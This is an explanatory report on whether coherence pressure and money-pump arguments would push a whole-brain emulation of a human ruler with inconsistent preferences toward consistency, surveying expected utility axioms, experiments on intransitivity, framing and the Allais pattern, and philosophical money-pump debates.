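# Coherence pressure on an emulated human ruler with inconsistent preferences

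## The emulated ruler and what coherent preferences are

A whole-brain emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and choose as that person would. Nobody has made one, but writers on the long-term future discuss the possibility, partly because an emulated person who gained unrivalled power might keep it for a very long time. This report calls such a person the ruler. The ruler would be a sovereign, meaning an agent that acts on its own goals and has final authority. It might run as one copy or many.

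An emulated ruler would have human preferences, which are partly inconsistent. Someone may prefer one job to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Decision theory, the formal study of how agents choose, contains an argument that such preferences can lead their holder to lose something for nothing through a series of trades known as a money pump. Coherence pressure is the supposed pressure on an inconsistent agent to become consistent, since it will either keep losing or notice the problem and fix its preferences. No emulated ruler exists, so we can only infer from mathematics, experiments on ordinary people and arguments in moral philosophy whether this pressure would act on a ruler with no rivals, and what the ruler would have to give up by yielding to it.

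### What an emulation copies

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes the method many people expect to become feasible first. Technicians freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, recording the neurons and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave. The procedure destroys the original brain.

Copying a brain in this way differs from imitating a person's behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up,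 whereas an emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

A program trained on a politician's speeches might be more consistent than the politician, or inconsistent in different places. A faithful emulation should have the politician's own inconsistencies, because it would make the same choices for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that how much biology a copy must include to be that faithful is an open question. The case of the ruler assumes that someone has answered it.

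The field is a long way from that point. The newest result, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), used the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord to build a network of 172,433 simulated neurons. In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of 32 odour sources, while a version with shuffled connections reached 18%. The largest human brain sample mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain according to a report by Zanichelli and colleagues. One of that report's co-authors, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks a human brain running on a computer is likely within a few decades but not within a few years.

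Chalmers considers whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He leans towards yes on the first question and is unsure about the second. The ruler's choices do not depend on whether the emulation is conscious, since a perfect functional copy would behave as the original would have either way. The question of identity is harder to set aside, because what a copy wants may depend on who it believes it is.

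### Why emulations appear in writing on lock-in

Value lock-in is a state after which the values of those in power are very unlikely to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They make no strong claim about how likely lock-in is.

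Emulations first enter their argument as a way to store values. Writing preserves too little for this. The Bible's writers, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about a moral dilemma created by modern technology. With an emulation, an institution could keep the whole mind and ask it. Digital error correction would protect the file from small faults, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

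Death has also ended regimes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They point out that AGI systems would not age and, with enough copies, would survive accidents and assassination. They are discussing designed AI, but the same should hold for an emulation, which is also software. It is less clear how much longer this would keep a ruler in power. They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, which suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. If that is right, most dictators fall for other reasons, and an ageless ruler would need further protection against rivals and disloyal subordinates. The case of the emulated ruler assumes that protection.

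An emulated person could also have less power than a ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a scheme in which an institution stores one or more minds and starts them afresh whenever its principles do not settle a case. If other people decide when to start such a mind and whether to follow its advice, it is only an adviser. An emulated ruler is the extreme case, in which nobody can overrule the emulation or repair the damage from its mistakes.

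For long-term control of this kind, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly have newly designed AI in mind, which they expect to arrive earlier than emulations and to allow finer control over its goals. They name two drawbacks of using emulations instead. One is that human goals are partly agent-relative, meaning that they refer to the person who holds them. If a ruler who wants to be happy is copied a thousand times, each copy wants its own happiness, which could set the copies against one another. Chalmers's second question is relevant here. He imagines that a man named Dave has his brain scanned without harm, so that a biological Dave and a digital Dave both exist. He thinks the biological Dave would naturally regard himself as the original and the other as a branch. Copies of a ruler might well make similar distinctions among themselves, particularly over who is in charge.

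The other drawback is needless value drift. Value drift is a change in an agent's values that the agent did not endorse beforehand, and people are prone to it. Hunger, age, social pressure, new information and new arguments all change what they want. An emulation might escape the first two, depending on what its makers simulate, but the rest would still affect it. The paper suggests that engineers might modify emulations to be more single-minded and drift less, or that strong institutions might compensate, for instance by resetting a copy to an earlier state.

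Both drawbacks are distinct from inconsistency. Two copies can each have consistent preferences and still fight over a throne that both want. A mind can drift from one consistent set of values to another. And a single copy that never changed could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Solving both of the problems that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise would therefore not answer the question about coherence.

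### What coherent preferences are

A preference relation compares options in pairs. A ≿ B means that an agent regards A as at least as good as B. If A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. The options include lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. For example, pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and otherwise yields C. The relation is between the options themselves, so an agent whose choice between the same two options changes with their wording does not yet have a single preference relation to examine.

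Preferences are coherent, in the sense used by expected utility theory, if they satisfy four axioms.

*Completeness* means that for any options A and B, A ≿ B, B ≿ A, or both. For example, a ruler deciding whether to restore a forest or a cathedral either prefers one of them or is indifferent.

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. This looks like indifference from outside, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. If the ruler is indifferent between the forest and the cathedral, adding a few trees should make it prefer the forest. If it still cannot rank them, its preferences are incomplete.

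*Transitivity* requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. For example, a ruler who prefers a republic to a monarchy, and a monarchy to anarchy, must also prefer a republic to anarchy.

The plainest failure is a cycle, as with the three jobs above.

*Independence* means that for any A, B and C, and any probability p above zero, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water.

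The reasoning is that the water cannot affect the comparison. If the coin lands on the water side, the drinker gets water under either gamble. If it lands on the other side, the choice is between tea and coffee, and the drinker already has a preference between those.

*Continuity* means that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse than B. For example, someone who prefers two pounds to one pound, and one pound to dying, would accept some small enough risk of death for the extra pound.

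Continuity requires a ruler to accept a small enough chance of a terrible outcome in exchange for a modest gain. People do this when they cross a road to save a little money, so the requirement is less reckless than it sounds. But a ruler who held that no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of a particular atrocity would violate continuity, and many people would think better of the ruler for it.

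In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows when an agent meets conditions of this sort. In its usual modern form, their theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when one can assign each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose lottery L yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and lottery M yields it with probability qᵢ. Then:

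L ≿ M if and only if Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ)

An example shows where the utility numbers come from. Let the best outcome be prosperity, with utility 1, and the worst be ruin, with utility 0. Stagnation lies between them. Continuity, together with the other axioms, implies that the ruler finds some gamble between prosperity and ruin exactly as good as stagnation for certain. If that gamble has a 70% chance of prosperity, stagnation gets utility 0.7.

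Suppose the ruler must choose between two new gambles. The first is an even chance of stagnation or ruin, and the second is a 40% chance of prosperity and otherwise ruin. The ruler finds stagnation as good as a 70% chance of prosperity and otherwise ruin, so independence lets us substitute that gamble for stagnation in the first one. The first gamble is then worth the same as a 35% chance of prosperity and otherwise ruin, so the ruler must take the second. The formula gives the same answer, with values of 0.35 and 0.40. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the ruler can compare any two gambles without the comparisons contradicting each other.

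The ruler does not need to do any of this arithmetic. The numbers represent a pattern in the ruler's preferences and do not measure pleasure or moral worth. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Even a tyrant who always prefers outcomes with more suffering can satisfy every axiom.

The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms, but it does not by itself imply that anyone should satisfy them. If an agent violates an axiom, no function u fits all its preferences in the way the formula requires, yet the agent has made no mathematical mistake. Concluding that it should satisfy the axioms requires a further premise, perhaps that violations lead to losses or that the axioms are requirements of rationality in their own right, and philosophers dispute both.

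If the ruler's preferences violate at least one axiom, someone could exploit the ruler by offering trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own standards.

A second is repair, in which the ruler's preferences change until they are coherent. Repair removes cycles in the preferences, which a rule that only limits choices does not do. A ruler could block one kind of loss by resolving never to pay for something it had earlier traded away, but it would still have the cyclic preferences that led to the loss. If the ruler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of the three preferences leaves a consistent ranking, and each reversal puts a different option on top. The axioms provide no basis for choosing among these reversals. If A, B and C were ways of organising a society, everyone living under the ruler would have a stake in which preference was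 reversed.

The remaining possibility is that the ruler stays inconsistent. It neither loses its resources because of the cycles and gaps in its preferences nor feels moved to remove them, and they persist for as long as it governs. One outcome can also lead to another, since losses from a run of bad trades might eventually prompt the ruler to repair its preferences.

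## How human preferences are inconsistent

A faithful emulation would inherit the inconsistencies of the person it copied. The best evidence of what those inconsistencies would be comes from decades of experiments by psychologists and economists on living people, mostly students choosing between small gambles.

Experimenters observe choices and must infer preferences from them. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A. She may have cyclic preferences, or she may have misread a question or changed her mind between choices. Either of the last two could happen to someone whose preferences were transitive at every moment, and much of the research on cycles is an argument about how to tell these cases apart.

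### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cycles comes from a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky, *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles, each paying a single prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
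| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chance rises by 1/24 and the prize falls by 25 cents with each step down the table. Tversky drew the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, on which 1/24 is a thin slice.

Now suppose a participant ignores small differences in chance. If the chances of winning two gambles differ by more than 3/24, she takes the better chance. Otherwise she takes the bigger prize. She will choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, each time for the extra 25 cents. But the chances for a and e differ by 4/24, so she chooses e over a. Her preferences form a cycle, although she followed the same sensible-looking rule each time. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) shows that the lower her threshold, the shorter the cycle. If she ignores only differences of 1/24, she prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

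Tversky first screened 18 students and kept the eight whose answers suggested such a rule. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, and they played one of their chosen gambles for real money after each session. Nobody answered the same way every time, so Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. He reported that five of the eight had significantly cyclic preferences by that standard.

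In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistics, and their corrected test left only one significant case. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over twenty years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

### People who switch between orders

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also think that Tversky's way of counting was wrong in principle. They imagine a student who regularly meets his advisor and always offers her two of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over many meetings, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. By Tversky's standard, her preferences are cyclic.

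In fact she always picks whichever place is nearer. On Mondays she teaches next to A and ranks the places A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches next to B and ranks them B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches near C and ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices from different days. Majority voting can also produce a cycle, even if every voter has a consistent ranking.

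Some patterns of choice cannot arise in this way. If a person always chooses from some transitive ranking, whichever one she holds at the time, then for any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This condition is called the triangle inequality. The advisor's sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, or exactly 1, so she satisfies it. Another professor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His sum is 1.1, so he violates it, even though he looks more consistent than she does. No mixture of rankings could produce his choices, because any mixture that matched his first two percentages would rank A over C at least 80% of the time.

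Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants and found one clear violation and one borderline violation. They then tested 18 unscreened students on updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two further sets. One student significantly violated the condition, on two of the three sets. The other 52 combinations of student and set were compatible with switching between transitive orders. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting about 77% of randomly generated violations in simulations. The researchers concluded that unambiguous evidence for cyclic preferences was lacking.

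Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence was weak but thought their test could miss real cycles. For example, a person might answer all three questions in each of 100 rounds, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 rounds and showing the opposite cycle in the other 34. Her preferences are cyclic in every round, yet her sum is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34, or 0.98, so she passes. This happens because the test uses only the overall percentages, which don't show which answers she gave together in a round.

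Birnbaum also found a problem with the test's assumption that each answer is a fresh draw from the person's mixture of rankings. For 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment, answers were more similar in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart. One student gave the same cyclic answers about four of the gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. She usually took the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the list, and the better chance of winning when they were three steps apart.

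Birnbaum suspects that a few of Tversky's participants had real cycles, but he doubts that they followed Tversky's rule. His evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which one gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25 and the other paid $7.25 or $1.25, with the same chance of the larger amount in both. He and a colleague estimated that 95% of people preferred the first gamble when that chance was 5%, but only 7% did when it was 95%. Someone who compares gambles one feature at a time should ignore a chance that both share. Birnbaum suggests that the cycles come from an illusion that makes two slightly different wheels look identical.

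### The later case for real cycles

An illusion cannot be the whole explanation. Ranyard and colleagues point out that some participants in a 1977 experiment still produced cycles even though it gave the chances as numbers.

Their explanation is that people weigh the difference in chance against the difference in prize, and that the two grow at different rates as the gambles get further apart. Suppose a participant feels the prize difference as 1 for neighbouring gambles, 2 for gambles two steps apart, and so on, while the difference in chance feels like 0.4 times the square of the number of steps. The prize difference outweighs the chance difference by 1 to 0.4 at one step and by 2 to 1.6 at two steps, but at three steps the chance difference is larger, by 3.6 to 3. So she prefers a to b and b to d, but d to a. She has taken both differences into account every time, and an emulation with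 more time to think or better eyesight might well do the same.

Ranyard and colleagues (2020) fitted this model to Tversky's data and six replications. A cyclic version fitted about a third of participants best, including 4 of 18 in Regenwetter and colleagues' data and 14 of 30 in Kalenscher and colleagues' study. But a transitive model also fitted roughly a third of those participants well.

A later paper, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), compared the models directly on five of the data sets, with 116 participants. For 41 of them (35%), the best-supported model was cyclic by Tversky's majority standard, and for 26 (22%) it was also cyclic by the stricter triangle inequality. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because these percentages count as non-cyclic a different 26 people whom Tversky and one later experimenter screened out and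 for whom no data survive.

They could also predict who would cycle. From a pretest or a separate set of choices, they picked out 29 people as likely to violate the majority standard, and the data strongly supported a cyclic model for 20 of them. The same was true of 5 of the 31 people they had not picked out. Random error would not carry over from one set of choices to another, but a stable habit of switching between the same few rankings might. These analyses also still rest on the percentages that Birnbaum distrusts.

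Birnbaum's own later experiment, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), avoids that weakness. He gave 24 students the same questions twice in each of 30 short sessions. He assumed that true preferences stay fixed within a session, so if a student's two answers to a question differ, at least one is a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is e, the two answers should differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if they differ 18% of the time, students make mistakes 10% of the time. From the error rate, he could estimate how often a student truly held a cyclic preference, and he could treat changes between sessions as changes of mind.

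He dropped two students who answered almost at random. Of the remaining 22, seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least some of the time. One held a cyclic preference on an estimated 95% of occasions. Another gave mostly transitive answers on two of the four sets of gambles for the first 21 sessions. After that, this student gave the same cyclic answers to every set, with no exceptions in the last eight sessions. Yet the student's overall percentages satisfied the triangle inequality on all four sets.

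This is the best evidence that some people have cyclic preferences, though the sample is small and Birnbaum chose gambles that had produced cycles before. An emulation would allow a cleaner experiment. Technicians could save the ruler's state, ask one question, restore the saved state and ask the next. A change of mind between questions then could not cause a cycle in the answers. Technicians could also estimate how much of the cycling was error by repeating this from many saved states.

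### Cycles from regret

Some preference cycles could arise because people compare what they get with what they might have had. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, assumes that people make this comparison and that one large regret weighs more than several small ones of the same total size. For example, three gambles could pay out according to the colour of a marble, with each colour equally likely.

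| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

All three gambles offer the same prizes with the same odds, so expected utility theory requires indifference between them. But someone who chooses B over A is $10 ahead on red or white and $20 behind on blue. If being $20 behind feels more than twice as bad as being $10 behind, she prefers A to B. By the same reasoning, she prefers B to C and C to A. A person who counts the colours on which each gamble wins has the opposite preferences, because B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each on two colours out of three.

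Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer tested the prediction in 1991 and found cycles in the direction of regret more often than the reverse. Random mistakes can produce the same imbalance, so it is weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than it seems. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. A single mistake, on A versus C, turns her answers into a cycle, and this happens about 8% of the time. The opposite cycle requires two mistakes and happens about 1% of the time. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of pooled data, including data from the 1991 experiment, only four significantly violated their condition. But pooling can hide individual cycles as well as create false ones.

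Birnbaum's study of 22 students is more informative here because its gambles allowed cycles in both directions. The three students with the highest rates of cyclic preference all cycled in the direction that counting wins would produce. Four others cycled in the direction that regret would produce, at estimated rates of 8% to 33%. In an earlier study of 100 people with similar gambles, which Birnbaum reanalysed, regret cycles made up about 18% of preference patterns and cycles in the other direction about 11%. So neither theory explains all the cycles. These cycles also concern prizes, so they are little evidence about the moral cycles that some philosophers argue for.

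### Choosing, pricing and wording

Other inconsistencies appear when experimenters ask the same question in two ways. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported what became known as preference reversals. In a typical pair of bets, the safer one has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average both pay about $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet and then name a higher selling price for the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments and tried to remove it in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals remained.

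A reversal violates transitivity if a price reveals the same preference as a choice. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. She would then prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safer bet. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether prices and choices reveal the same preferences in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to cyclic preferences and most of the rest to people overpricing the long shot. People seem to give too much weight to the dollars they could win when asked for a price in dollars. Most reversals therefore violate a requirement that the axioms presuppose, that different ways of asking for a preference should give the same answer.

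Framing dependence breaks a similar requirement, that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, participants imagined that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Two groups were given the same options, described differently. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% took the gamble.

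Because each participant saw only one version, the experiment does not show which individuals would have changed their answer. But participants were assigned to the groups at random, so such a large gap means that many would have. A project published in 2014 repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the effect again, though it was smaller than in the original. Some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two versions did not describe quite the same options to them. Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to a ruler's decisions, because a ruler would often learn about policies from somebody else's summary.

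### The Allais pattern

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. His example is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
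| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2, since it makes them rich for certain. They also choose gamble 4 over gamble 3, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4, so independence requires people to ignore those tickets when choosing within each pair. On tickets 1 to 11, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4. Anyone who chooses gamble 1 over gamble 2 should therefore also choose gamble 3 over gamble 4.

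No set of utilities can fit both choices. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 implies:

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives:

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 implies the same inequality with the sign reversed.

Kahneman and Tversky tried a version with smaller, imaginary prizes in their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. In the first choice, 82% of respondents took 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the shared 66% chance of 2,400 was removed from both options, 83% chose the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400.

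Mistakes and switching between consistent preferences, the explanations that cast doubt on cycles, do not work here. If everyone satisfied independence, the same share of people, p, would truly prefer the 2,400 option in both problems. With mistakes at rate e, the share who chose that option would be p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. If e is below half, this share is above half whenever p is above half, and below half whenever p is below half, even if e differs between the two problems. So mistakes of this kind cannot produce 82% in one problem and 17% in the other. Switching between consistent preferences cannot do so either, since each of those preferences would rank the two pairs alike.

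Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko pooled earlier experiments in 2022 and found the pattern most likely when the prizes were large and hypothetical. A ruler's stakes would be large and real, a combination that no laboratory can offer.

### Time inconsistency and incompleteness

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. If they keep to this pattern, they will plan to wait for the $110 and then change their minds on day 30. A common model divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. With k at 0.2, $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, less than the immediate $100. When both rewards are 30 days further off, the $110 is worth about $15.30 and the $100 about $14.30, so the person prefers the $110.

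Preferences like these violate dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan which seems best when it is made should still seem best when the time comes to carry it out, provided that nothing relevant has changed. The person's ranking on any given day may still be coherent and satisfy all four axioms. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that ask people to make the same choice twice. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger did this in 2015 with tedious tasks. When the day of work arrived, participants put off some of the tasks they had earlier assigned to it. Choices about payments of money showed much less inconsistency.

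Incompleteness is harder to observe. In most of the experiments on cycles, participants had to choose one of two gambles and could not say that they had no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this imposes completeness on the data, and they think completeness is unrealistic for gambles with complicated trade-offs. People who have to choose between gambles when they have no preference may pick arbitrarily, and arbitrary picks can look like a cycle. Two of these researchers later let participants declare indifference, and complete, transitive preferences still accounted for the answers. But an answer of "indifferent" does not show whether someone values two options equally or cannot compare them.

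A small improvement to one option, like the extra trees in the ruler's forest, would distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. In an example Birnbaum uses for a different argument, someone chooses a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris half the time, and would always choose Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone. Offered Rome plus a dollar or Paris, she still chooses each half the time, so her preferences seem incomplete. The example is imaginary, though most readers will recognise the feeling.

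Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported indirect evidence of inconsistent preferences in 2017. Most of their participants varied their answers when asked the same hard question three times in a row, even though they knew it would be repeated. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this. The participants may have had no preference to report, or they may have liked to spread their bets.

### Which inconsistencies are best supported

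The evidence is strongest for framing dependence and for reversals between choosing and pricing. These effects are large, and other researchers who looked for flaws found the same effects again. The Allais pattern has the next strongest support. Random mistakes and changes of mind do not explain it away, but its frequency varies considerably with the prizes. The evidence for time inconsistency is slightly weaker because the results for money and effort differ.

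Few people would deny that their preferences are sometimes incomplete, meaning that they cannot compare two options, and the ruler would face harder comparisons than the one between Paris and Rome. But there is little direct evidence of incompleteness, because almost any experiment records a choice whether or not the participant has a preference.

Strict cycles are the most disputed kind of inconsistency. On gambles designed to provoke them, between a fifth and a third of participants show cycles in analyses that allow for real cycles, but almost none do in analyses that allow for switching between transitive orders. It is fairly safe to infer that wording would sway some of an emulated ruler's choices and that the ruler would violate independence in some cases. It is much less certain whether the ruler would have any strict cycles, and that might depend on whose brain was copied. This matters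 for the argument about exploitation because the simplest money pump works only on an agent with a strict cycle.

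## The money-pump argument, step by step

Suppose the ruler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of its wealth to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. A trader offers it C, so it pays a unit and hands over A. The trader then offers B in exchange for C, and A in exchange for B, and the ruler pays a unit each time. It now has A again and 97 units, and the trader can start over.

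Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money-pump story in 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a professor pays a dean $20 three times to exchange one job contract for another and ends up with the contract he started with. Gustafsson tries to turn such stories into an argument that rationality requires every axiom of expected utility theory. For the ruler's cycle, the argument has six premises.

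1. The ruler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. When it prefers one option to another, it will give up at least a little of something it values to get the one it prefers.
3. At each choice, only the options it can still reach matter. Options it has already passed up do not.
4. In some possible series of offers, such a ruler would pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew all the offers in advance.
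5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. If certain preferences would force their holder to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is irrational to have them at all.

It follows that the ruler's preferences are irrational.

Premise 1 is empirical, and the experiments on cycles don't settle whether a given person would satisfy it. Premise 2 is easy to accept. The payment need not be money, so a ruler that owned everything could still give up time or anything else it cares about. If it cared only about things that come in whole units, it could accept a small chance of losing one.

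Premise 5 rules out paying for what one already has, but not missing a gain. Gustafsson restricts it this way because even a ruler with coherent preferences must sometimes miss a gain, so missing one cannot be a sign of incoherence. Suppose a trader keeps offering the ruler a little more money, without end, but will take it all back and charge a fee if the ruler never refuses. Wherever the ruler stops, it would have gained more by stopping later. But a ruler that looks ahead can avoid the fee.

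Premise 6 makes the odds of meeting such a trader irrelevant. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to land in. The argument therefore has a sweeping conclusion, but it does not predict any actual loss. It also leaves open whether anyone could make these offers to a ruler without rivals, and whether a loss would give the ruler a reason to change its values. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether the pump works on a ruler that thinks ahead, and whether the ruler should ignore options it has passed up.

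### A ruler that looks ahead

In the opening example, the ruler treats each offer as if it were the last. If it knows about all three offers, it can use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. It would accept the last trade because it prefers A with 97 units to B with 98. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore lead to A with 97 units, while refusing would leave it with C and 99. It prefers C with 99, so it would refuse. Accepting the first trade therefore means giving up A with 100 units for C with 99, which it prefers. The ruler pays one unit for C, refuses the second trade and is better off by its own standards.

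The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way to pump even an agent that reasons like this. The trader makes three offers in total, repeating any that the ruler refuses. Suppose the ruler has paid for C. If it refuses B, the trader will offer B again, and the ruler will accept because no offers remain, finishing with B and 98 units. If it accepts B the first time, it can go on to trade for A and finish with 97 units, which it prefers. By the same reasoning, if it had refused C at the start, it would have finished with B and 98 units. Its choice at the first offer is therefore between A with 97 units and B with 98. It prefers A with 97, so it makes all three trades, knowing what the result will be.

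This pump works only if the ruler trusts its own future judgement even after making a mistake, and the game theorist Ken Binmore questioned reasoning of this kind in 1987. If the ruler expects that after taking the first trade it would foolishly refuse B twice and end up with C, it should refuse the first trade and end up with B. Taking the first trade would then be a mistake, and it is not obviously irrational to distrust one's judgement after a mistake. A ruler that distrusted itself enough could therefore escape the pump.

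Gustafsson and Rabinowicz closed this gap in 2020 with the Upfront Money Pump. The ruler again starts with A and 100 units. The trader makes up to three offers, and trading ends as soon as the ruler accepts one.

| Offer | What the ruler ends with if it accepts |
|---|---|
| First | A and 99 units |
| Second | B and 100 units |
| Third | C and 100 units |

If it refuses all three offers, it keeps A and 100 units. But it would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get it C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept the second. Refusing the first would then get it B, and it prefers A with 99 units. So it accepts the first offer and pays one unit to keep A, which it already has.

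Because trading ends there, the ruler needs to trust its judgement only as long as it has made no mistakes. Suppose it reached the third offer without a mistake. It would then take C, so refusing B would have been a mistake, which contradicts the assumption. A ruler that has made no mistakes would therefore take B if it reached the second offer. But then refusing the first offer would also be a mistake, because the ruler would get B instead of A with 99 units.

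The loss can also be large. The trader can add an earlier offer of C with 98 units, which the ruler prefers to A with 99. Before that, the trader can offer B with 97 units, before that A with 96, and so on. After 99 additions, the first offer is A with no units, and the ruler accepts it as long as one unit never matters more to the ruler than the difference between the options. Gustafsson describes a version that takes more than $1 million.

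### Sticking to a plan

An observer would tell the ruler to refuse all three offers. In 1990, Edward McClennen defended a way of doing this, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. A resolute ruler would plan to refuse every offer and would finish with A and all 100 units. It would be rejecting premise 3, because its earlier plan would affect what it does now.

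The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the ruler has A, prefers C, and will get no further offers. Gustafsson asks what could make it refuse. It might act against its preference, but he thinks that is irrational if the preference already accounts for everything the ruler cares about. Or adopting the plan might change its preferences so that it now wants to keep A. In that case it escapes the pump by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is the change the argument was meant to support.

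The plan might also make the ruler unable to accept C. An emulation could perhaps do this by altering its own software. Gustafsson replies that the original problem did not include the option of binding oneself. If one adds it, one can also add a drawback large enough to make binding unattractive, and the pump works as before. Finally, the ruler might care about keeping to its plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because whatever reason the ruler had for making the plan no longer applies at the third offer.

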